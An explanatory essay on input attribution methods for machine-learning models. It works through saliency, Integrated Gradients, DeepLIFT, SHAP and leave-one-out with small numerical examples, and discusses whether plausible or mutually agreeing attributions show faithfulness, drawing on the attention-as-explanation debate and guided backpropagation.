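# Do Plausible Input Attributions Show What Drives a Model's Prediction?

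## What attribution methods compute, and what it means for an input to matter

Input attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or the letters of a DNA sequence, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap or a ranked list. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the areas where researchers have relied on such scores. The results often look sensible, but different methods often rank the same features differently. Readers need to know what the scores measure to judge whether either fact shows what drove the prediction.

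Suppose a classifier labels this film review positive: "Superb film. Funny, funny, funny film, never dull." If asked which words drove that label, most people would point to "superb" and "funny", and some would add "never dull". Attribution methods try to answer this question for the classifier itself, using different calculations. One is to delete a word and measure how far the output falls. Another is to measure how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in the word. A third is to take the gap between this review's score and the score of an empty review and divide it among the words.

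### The model, the baseline and the scores

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns one number, f(x). For a classifier, that number is the score of a single class, such as "positive", usually before it is converted into a probability. An attribution method returns a vector of scores φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), one for each feature.

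Most methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input against which to measure each feature's contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents its absence. Common choices are a black image, a vector of zeros, the average input, or a set of examples from the training data. No choice is neutral, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

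With a baseline in place, many methods obey an accounting rule called completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. The rule fixes the total and leaves open how to divide it.

A neural language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a gradient-based method gives a score for every number in the list. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual ways to combine these into one score per word. The first takes the length of the word's gradient vector, which is never negative. The second takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which can be positive or negative. Two teams that both report "gradient" scores for words may therefore have computed different quantities.

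### Saliency, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Saliency is the oldest and simplest of the gradient methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network has no single weight running from a pixel to the output. They therefore approximated the network near the given image by a linear function, whose weights are the partial derivatives of the class score, and kept their absolute values:

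φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

One backward pass through the network gives every derivative. Saliency needs no baseline because it describes only how the output responds to very small changes around the input. It also discards the sign of each derivative, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency out of their comparison for that reason in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

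Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The inventors of Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input feature by its gradient, wanted sharper heatmaps. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the method as treating the network as if it were a linear model, with f(x) equal to f(0) plus the sum of these products. The method therefore uses an all-zero input as its baseline, without the user choosing it.

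Both methods depend on the slope at a single point, and a network can be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU(z), the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient score is zero, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output.

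Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over the whole route from baseline to input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line between x′ and x, averages the gradients, and multiplies by the feature's change from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. Completeness holds in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

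### DeepLIFT, through one unit

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT serves a similar purpose without the many intermediate points. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, records every unit's activation both times, and passes the differences backwards. Each connection gets a multiplier, which is the earlier unit's contribution to the change in the later unit, divided by the change in the earlier unit. DeepLIFT combines these multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each path from a feature to the output and adding up the results.

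For a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear step the Rescale rule sets it to the ratio of the two differences, Δoutput/Δinput, where ordinary backpropagation would use the slope. Consider one unit that receives the counts of "superb" and "funny":

z = 2 · superb + 1 · funny − 2, and y = ReLU(z)

The review has one "superb" and three "funny"s. With a baseline of zero for both counts, the calculation runs as follows.

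1. On the baseline, z = −2 and y = 0. On the review, z = 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 and y = 3.
2. The differences are Δz = 5 and Δy = 3. "Superb" supplies 2 of the 5 and "funny" supplies 3.
3. The Rescale multiplier for the ReLU is Δy/Δz = 3/5 = 0.6.
4. "Superb" scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and "funny" scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The total is 3, which equals Δy, so completeness holds.

Gradient times input would give 2 and 3 here, because the slope of the ReLU is 1 when z is positive. Their sum, 5, exceeds the actual change by 2, which is the constant the unit subtracts. If more layers followed, we would multiply 1.2 and 1.8 by the multipliers from those layers. When Δz is close to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. They also propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

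Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to backpropagating gradients with each nonlinearity's slope replaced by its average slope between baseline and input. It can therefore be seen as a one-step approximation to Integrated Gradients. In their experiments the approximation was usually good, particularly on simple models, but it was poor on recurrent networks whose units multiply one another, where DeepLIFT does not even satisfy completeness.

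### Shapley values, SHAP and DeepSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For attribution the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S are present. Add the features one at a time in some order and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

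φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the unit above, adding "superb" first changes y by 0, since 2 − 2 = 0. Adding it second raises y from 1 to 3. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 1, and the value for "funny" is 2. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, and 20 features already have over a million subsets, so almost everyone approximates.

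The formula does not define the output "when only S is present", because most models cannot run with parts of their input missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines v(S) as the expected output given the known values of the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed v, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The theorem does not justify the choice of v, though people often cite it as a reason to prefer SHAP. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement among Shapley-based methods to the choice of v.

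DeepSHAP applies DeepLIFT's backward pass to estimate SHAP values quickly. Lundberg and Lee's original version used one baseline, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, proved that for a whole background distribution the right procedure is to compute Shapley values against each background example separately and average the results. DeepSHAP in its current form does this with DeepLIFT scores, over a set D of baselines:

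φ(f, x) = (1/|D|) · Σ over x′ in D of φ(f, x, x′)

DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT as a biased estimate of Shapley values for one baseline, and DeepSHAP as a biased estimate of their average over many baselines. Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but the unit above is a counterexample, because the Rescale rule gives 1.2 and 1.8 where the Shapley values are 1 and 2. Scientists still use the method. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) used it to score the measurement bits that a neural network receives when it corrects errors in a quantum computer.

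The choice of baselines can change attributions considerably. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, compared a single all-black baseline with 1,000 random training images on an image classifier. With the black baseline, dark pixels got almost no credit even where they formed an important part of the object, because the formula gives no credit to a pixel that does not differ from its baseline. In a second experiment, they used two sets of baselines to explain one model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as the baseline, age and sex dominated the scores. With other older men as the baseline, sex dropped out, age became less important, and physical activity became much more important.

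### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct procedure changes one feature and runs the model again:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Papers on images often call this occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used an early version, covering a whole region of a picture at a time and tracking the classifier's output. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained sentiment classifiers on sentences from film reviews, erased one word at a time, and recorded the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Erasing "masterpiece" hurt their best network the most. Some erasures improved its predictions, such as removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which made the network better at recognising the sentence as strongly positive.

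The procedure runs the model once per feature, which takes little compute for a sentence but a lot for a large photograph. The scores need not add up to any particular total, because each deletion starts from the full input.

### All of them on one linear model

Suppose the classifier is very simple. It counts four words, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds a constant:

f(x) = 2.0 · superb + 1.0 · funny − 1.5 · dull + 0.1 · film − 0.5

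The model labels a review positive when f(x) is above zero. The review contains "superb" once, "funny" three times, "dull" once and "film" twice, so f(x) = 2.0 + 3.0 − 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 3.2. The table gives the scores, first against a baseline of zero counts and then against two background reviews. One background review contains "funny" twice and "film" twice, and the other contains "dull" twice and "film" four times.

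| Word | Count | Weight | Saliency | Score, zero baseline | Average background count | Score, background baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| funny | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| dull | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| film | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.1 |

Every baseline-based method produces the zero-baseline column. The slope for each word equals its weight at every input, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give weight times count. DeepLIFT gives the same result because its multiplier for a linear layer is the weight. Deleting all three "funny"s lowers the output from 3.2 to 0.2, a leave-one-out effect of 3.0. The Shapley value is also 3.0, because "funny" adds 3.0 no matter which words were added before it. The column sums to 3.7, which is the output of 3.2 minus the baseline output of −0.5.

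When the two background reviews serve as the baseline, the methods still agree, except for gradient times input, which always uses a baseline of zero. For the other methods, each score is the weight times the word's count minus its background average, (count − average), which is the formula Lundberg and Lee give for SHAP on linear models with independent features. The scores in this column sum to 3.9, and adding the average output on the background reviews, −0.7, gives 3.2 again. (Lundberg and Lee start from the model's constant term, here −0.5, which is correct only when the weighted background averages sum to zero.) "Dull" now scores zero because the background reviews also contain it once on average.

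Saliency instead gives the size of the weight. It ranks "dull" above "funny" without showing that one of them counts against the label. A word with a weight of 2.5 that never occurs in the review would rank first by saliency, even though its zero-baseline score would be zero. Saliency still correctly measures how far the output would move if the review had one more "funny" or one more "dull".

Bilodeau and colleagues remark that most attribution methods are accurate on linear models, so distinguishing between the methods requires more complex models. Baseline-based methods give different scores on nonlinear models because a word's effect depends on the other words present.

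### Plausible, faithful and causally important

The linear classifier also shows how a plausible attribution can be wrong. A human reader takes "never dull" as praise, but this classifier ignores "never" and subtracts 1.5 for "dull". An attribution that credited the phrase with helping the positive label would misdescribe this calculation, yet most readers would find it more plausible than the correct score of −1.5.

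Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call these two qualities plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for an attribution means how well the scores match what people would consider good reasons for the prediction. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and they argue for treating it as a matter of degree because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They also point out that heatmaps rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. This assumption holds for the word-counting classifier but is doubtful for a large network, and they do not endorse it.

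Causal importance is narrower and easier to define. It is the change in the model's output under a stated intervention, meaning a deliberate change to a feature made to see how the output responds. The intervention must be stated because the answer depends on it, even in the linear example. Deleting one "funny" lowers the output by 1.0, deleting all three lowers it by 3.0, and cutting the count to the background average lowers it by 2.0. Each is a correct measure of how important "funny" was. Bilodeau and colleagues ask how f behaves as one feature moves within a given distance of its present value. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would change a loan decision needs this local measure, and a comparison with a distant baseline may not answer that question.

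Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) apply the same idea to SHAP in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and ask what values should replace the features that are left out. Lundberg and Lee's definition conditions on the known features, so the missing ones take values that usually accompany them. Janzing and colleagues argue that this confuses observing a value with setting it. In their example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the second feature has no effect on the output. The two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the conditional version gives each feature a score of 1/4. The second feature gets half the credit because knowing it reveals the first. Drawing the missing feature from its overall distribution instead, as an intervention would require, gives scores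 of 1/2 and 0.

The second answer seems clearly right for the question of what drives the model. Its drawback is that computing it requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Lundberg and Lee's own software mostly used the overall distribution anyway, as an easier-to-compute approximation to the conditional one.

None of these quantities measures what causes the outcome in the world. Adding "superb" to the review raises the classifier's score but does not improve the film or the reviewer's opinion of it, because the opinion leads to the words and not the reverse. A high score for blood pressure in a mortality model shows that the prediction depends on blood pressure, but not whether lowering it would prolong anyone's life. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how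 the data arose. This warning is sound for claims about patients or films but too strong for claims about the model, because anyone with access to the model can set its inputs at will and observe the output. The only causal knowledge Janzing and colleagues need is that the inputs produce the output.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Researchers usually compare two attribution methods by how they rank the features, ignoring the sizes of the scores. Two common statistics for this range from −1, for exactly reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

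Kendall's tau counts pairs. For every pair of features, check whether both methods put the same one first. With C pairs in agreement, D in disagreement and no ties among n features,

τ = (C − D)/(n(n − 1)/2)

In the linear example, the order of the four words by the size of their zero-baseline scores is funny, superb, dull, film. Their order by saliency is superb, dull, funny, film. Of the six pairs of words, two are in a different order (funny and superb, funny and dull) and four are in the same order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.2 therefore means that two methods order 60% of pairs the same way, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated orderings.

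Spearman's rho uses the distance between a feature's two ranks. With dᵢ for that distance and again no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

"Superb" is second in one list and first in the other, "funny" is first and third, "dull" is third and second, and "film" is last in both. The squared differences in rank are 1, 4, 1 and 0, which sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Rho is usually somewhat larger than tau on the same data, so rho and tau values are not comparable.

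The result also depends on whether the ranking uses the scores' signs. If it does, "dull" drops to last place in the zero-baseline ranking, behind "film". Three pairs then agree and three disagree, so tau falls from 0.33 to 0, and rho also falls to 0. Published comparisons typically compute the statistic for each input and report the mean, as *Order in the Court* (2021) does with Kendall's tau over 500 test examples per dataset.

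## The view that plausible and agreeing attributions are evidence

A classifier that correctly labels film reviews it never saw in training must rely on something in the text that correlates with the writer's opinion. Words of praise and complaint are the obvious candidates, and human readers rely on them too. So if an attribution method gives its highest scores to "superb" and "funny", it has picked out words that the model probably uses. The method itself contains no information about films or English, so unless it picked those words by luck, the most likely explanation is that they scored highly because the model uses them.

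This argument is strongest for tasks that people do well and can explain, such as judging the tone of a review. It is weaker for DNA sequences, where even experts may not know what to expect. It is also weaker for models that rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about.

### What a plausible result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a plausible result should change someone's mind. In terms of odds,

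P(faithful | plausible) / P(unfaithful | plausible) = P(faithful) / P(unfaithful) × P(plausible | faithful) / P(plausible | unfaithful)

The left side is the odds that an attribution is faithful, given that it looks plausible. The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone looked at it. The last fraction compares how often faithful and unfaithful attributions look plausible. (Treating faithfulness as all or nothing is a simplification.)

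How strongly plausibility supports faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful attributions also look plausible. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an attribution is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that faithful attributions look plausible 80% of the time. If unfaithful attributions look plausible only 20% of the time, seeing a plausible one raises the probability that it is faithful from 0.50 to 0.80. If they look plausible 70% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.53, so a plausible heatmap is almost no evidence of faithfulness.

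Both sides can accept the 80% but disagree about the second probability. It would be low if unfaithful methods produced something like random scores, because these would seldom rank the few emotive words in a long review at the top. It would be high if unfaithful methods tended to give high scores to the same conspicuous words or shapes that people notice. Researchers can also raise it by choosing which results to publish. Someone who tries five methods and publishes the most sensible heatmap will have a sensible one whether or not any of the five is faithful.

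By the same rule, an implausible result counts against a method. With the first set of numbers, an attribution that looks wrong has only a 0.20 chance of being faithful. This is awkward for anyone who uses attributions to find faults in a model, because a faithful attribution of a faulty model should look wrong.

### What agreement adds

The convergence argument compares agreement between attribution methods to agreement between thermometers. A mercury thermometer depends on a liquid expanding, and a resistance thermometer depends on the electrical properties of a wire, so they would rarely be wrong in the same way. If both read 38.5 °C, the temperature is very probably close to that. Similarly, leave-one-out needs only the model's outputs, while Integrated Gradients uses its gradients. According to the argument, if both rank "superb" as the most important word, they are unlikely to both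 be wrong.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each method ranks "superb" first with probability 0.8 if it mattered most and 0.2 if it did not. If the odds start even, one such result raises the probability that "superb" mattered most to 0.80. Two such results from methods with independent errors multiply the odds by 4 twice, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.94. But if the second method always repeats the first one's errors, the probability stays at 0.80, no matter how closely the two heatmaps match.

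Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence when the methods are not independent, and many popular ones, such as Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, are closely related. Researchers also tend to give every method the same baseline, so a poor choice distorts all the results together, and the methods can agree on a wrong attribution.

Methods can also agree on a feature that has nothing to do with the task. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that steady background noise may get high scores from several models or several explanation methods and so look like a robust finding. It adds that the usual similarity measures do not check whether the agreement exceeds chance. But the noise example weakens the convergence argument less than it seems to, because if the model does use the noise, methods that agree on it are right about the model,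 and the problem is the model's reliance on noise.

Careful supporters of the convergence view make this distinction. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanation methods, holds that agreement between methods can increase confidence that a pattern does not depend on the method used, but does not take agreement to mean that the model is correct, fair or causally valid.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the idea to agreement between models, which it turns into a score for each prediction. The paper recommends reporting the explanation "with confidence" when the score exceeds 0.7. Its validation test calculated the score from four models and checked whether a fifth gave a matching explanation. The fifth matched 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time, barely better than chance, when it was below 0.5. This is good evidence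 that agreement among some models predicts agreement with another. It doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to any of the models, because the test compares explanations only with other explanations.

### The inference in practice

People who use these methods often rely on plausibility. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, used by 70.6%. Asked how they had evaluated their explanations, 44.1% said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% had run sanity checks, 35.3% had used quantitative metrics and 11.8% had conducted user studies, while 23.5% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it from what they expected. Respondents could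 give several answers, so these groups may overlap.

The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The 44.1% is also ambiguous, because a doctor who compares a heatmap with medical knowledge may be checking either the model or the attribution while taking the other for granted. A heatmap that looks right will probably reassure the doctor about both, but if it looks wrong, the doctor can't tell from the comparison alone which is at fault. The same share of respondents, 44.1%, reported that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a challenge.

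A sleep medicine study used both plausibility and agreement. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight professional scorers a neural network that detects arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings with dozens of channels. They used DeepLIFT to explain the network's predictions. In an appendix, they compared it with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. The two methods' rankings of the channels had a correlation of 0.93, which they cited as evidence that their choice of DeepLIFT was robust.

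The 0.93 is less impressive because it comes from one randomly selected arousal and compares only total scores for whole channels. Within a channel, the two methods' scores for individual moments correlated only weakly in most cases and moderately in one, the abdominal breathing signal. The scorers had to judge these moment-by-moment explanations, which are more detailed than the channel totals. The methods were also far from independent, since both work from differences or slopes between a baseline and the input, and both used the same baseline of random noise. Kraft and colleagues acknowledged that this baseline might produce artefacts in some channels.

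The scorers gave the explanations an average plausibility rating of 8.5 out of 10. Yet the channels with the highest overall scores were abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing, and clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG, the recording of brain activity. One scorer remarked that the data the AI used differed greatly from what evaluators normally look at. Experts can evidently find an explanation plausible even when it departs from their own criteria, so a high rating is weaker evidence of faithfulness.

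The explanations may still have been useful. When scorers used the system to review their own work, they did about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one, measured against the clinical labels used to train the network. But the transparent version also showed the network's confidence and its decision threshold, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from DeepLIFT.

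### The attention debate

The practice of testing an explanation by whether it agrees with others largely comes from a dispute about attention. An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the network's internal vectors for those positions. The weights are easy to display as a heatmap, and many researchers had presented them as showing which words were responsible for a prediction.

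Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if this were so, attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, on tasks including sentiment, medical diagnosis and question answering. For each test example, they calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and two other rankings of the words, by gradient and by leave-one-out effect. They repeated the comparison on a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging. The table gives some of the mean correlations.

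| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), positive | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts, hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes, positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 69% of word pairs in the same order. Jain and Wallace suggested that the recurrent network caused this disagreement. The vector at the position of "superb" may already contain information from every other word when the attention layer weighs it, so a heavy weight there need not reflect the word itself.

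The low correlation with attention could have come from the many unimportant words in a long text, whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but answered that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Except on one dataset, those two correlated better with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This is the convergence argument at its best, because the two methods calculate importance differently and still roughly agree.

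They did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as "ground truth", and they called it subjective how strong a correlation should be before an explanation counts as reliable. However, their comparison with leave-one-out is meaningful without any consensus, because leave-one-out measures the effect of an intervention, deleting a single word. A low correlation with it shows directly that attention weights are a poor guide to that effect.

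Their second test was to change the attention weights of a trained network while leaving everything else alone. They could often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered ones emphasised "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would be a misleading account of what was responsible for the prediction.

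Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to this second experiment. They argued that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained alongside all the others, so swapping in arbitrary weights for one review at a time does not show that any trained network would behave that way. They also held that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

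They proposed four tests. In the first, they made the attention weights equal and retrained the network. On the hockey and baseball posts, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Learned attention weights therefore added little to performance on this task, so results from it can't settle the dispute. The correlations in the table are lowest on this task, which makes them weaker evidence against attention than they appear. In the second test, they retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much this alone changes the attention weights.

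In the third test, they gave the attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. For diabetes, this model's F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent network. Attention had evidently captured something useful about the words. In the fourth, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This worked, though to a lesser degree than Jain and Wallace's method, and the resulting weights usually worked poorly in the simple model.

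Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that researchers seeking the one true, faithful explanation should be wary of attention. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered attention weights, observed the predictions, and reached a similar position. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, and that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects better than the size of the weights.

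Researchers kept using the correlation test after the argument about attention. *Order in the Court*, which opposes the practice and calls it "agreement as evaluation", lists several later uses. For example, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) modified a recurrent network so that its attention correlated better with Integrated Gradients, and Abnar and Zuidema (2020) showed that their way of tracing attention through a network's layers correlated better with the effects of blanking out words. These studies treated agreement as a sign of quality, a stronger use of the test than that of Jain and Wallace, who had mainly treated a lack of agreement as a warning.

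### Training models so that explainers agree

It is also possible to make agreement a goal of training. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty for disagreement to the quantity a network minimises as it learns:

total loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement between two explainers

The explainers were plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The disagreement term combines two correlations between their scores, one for the sizes and one for the ranks. λ sets the weight on agreement relative to accuracy.

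They tested this on three small tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two explainers ordered the same way rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in training. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input, the share rose from 56% to 79%. With λ at 0.5, accuracy on the housing data fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, still above a linear model's 81.5%.

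Schwarzschild and colleagues claim only modest benefits for this agreement. They write that it does not inherently make a model more interpretable, but that it "may lend more trust" to the explanations and serves as a sanity check, because the choice of explainer then matters less to the people affected. They did not test whether people make better judgements with such models.

They did check whether the explainers had come to agree on uninformative rankings. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones with no predictive value, then counted how often an explainer ranked at least one of these in its top five. On the electricity data, this happened with LIME for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with 98.5% for a random ranking. On the housing data, however, SHAP's rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4% after consensus training. Overall,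 the test makes it unlikely that the explainers agreed by becoming uninformative, but it cannot show whether they rank the real features correctly.

The penalty changes the network, not the explainers. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it made the networks closer to linear. That would be a good reason to trust the agreement, because most attribution methods agree on a linear model by all being correct. But linearity is probably not the whole explanation, because weight decay also made the networks more linear and barely improved agreement. Rewarding agreement also makes it weaker evidence under Bayes' rule, since a network trained to make two explainers match may learn to do so even where both are wrong. The improved agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad is more reassuring, because the training did not reward agreement between those two.

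## The view that plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an attribution is faithful by judging how plausible it is. To do that, they would already have to know how the model reached its prediction, and then they would not need an attribution method. People do know how they would perform the task themselves, so their approval measures how well the attribution matches their own reasons.

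By the same argument, comparing attributions with human annotations cannot show whether they are faithful. Annotators underline words that support the correct label, such as those that make a review positive, but the classifier may have used other words. This matters most when the classifier is wrong, because annotators may not have underlined whatever misled it.

Testing whether explanations help users does not show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. The case is extreme, but any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy would have some of the same effect. The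 sleep scorers who did better with the transparent system may have benefited in this way.

The argument applies only to people's opinions of a finished heatmap. Someone who does not understand a model can still check the heatmap by deleting a word and seeing whether the output changes, and the result does not depend on what anyone finds convincing.

The distinction is now common in the field. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal) as complementary measures of quality. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would believe it and act on it.

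None of this shows that plausible attributions are often unfaithful. Supporting that claim requires mechanisms that produce sensible-looking maps regardless of what the model computes. Researchers have found several, mostly in image classifiers, and under Bayes' rule each one makes a plausible map weaker evidence of faithfulness.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Plain saliency maps tend to be noisy. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner ones by changing how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through units that were active on the image and sets it to zero at the rest. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero.

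Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the clean maps in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by studying an untrained network with random weights. The network compares many small filters with every patch of the image, passes each match through a ReLU, and adds up the results using separate output weights for each class. For a given patch y, each filter w that matches it (w · y > 0) adds a copy of its own pattern to the map, multiplied by a number that depends on the filter's output weight V.

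1. With plain saliency the multiplier is V, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The contributions mostly cancel, and the map is noise.
2. With guided backpropagation the multiplier is max(V, 0), which is never negative, so the contributions add up.
3. Each matching filter is random, but all of them resemble the patch a little. Their other differences cancel in the average, which leaves a scaled copy of the patch.
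4. The copies of all the patches together redraw the image.

The choice of class affects only V, and the average of max(V, 0) is the same for every class. The maps for "cat" and "fire engine" are therefore nearly identical. Nie and colleagues proved that the map approaches the image itself as the number of filters grows, and in their experiments 256 filters were enough to produce a recognisable cat.

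A trained network redraws only part of the image because its early filters respond to features such as edges. Plain patches of background drop out and the object remains, which makes the map look even more like an explanation. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the final, fully connected layers combine these features into a decision, but replacing their trained weights with random ones left the guided map almost the same.

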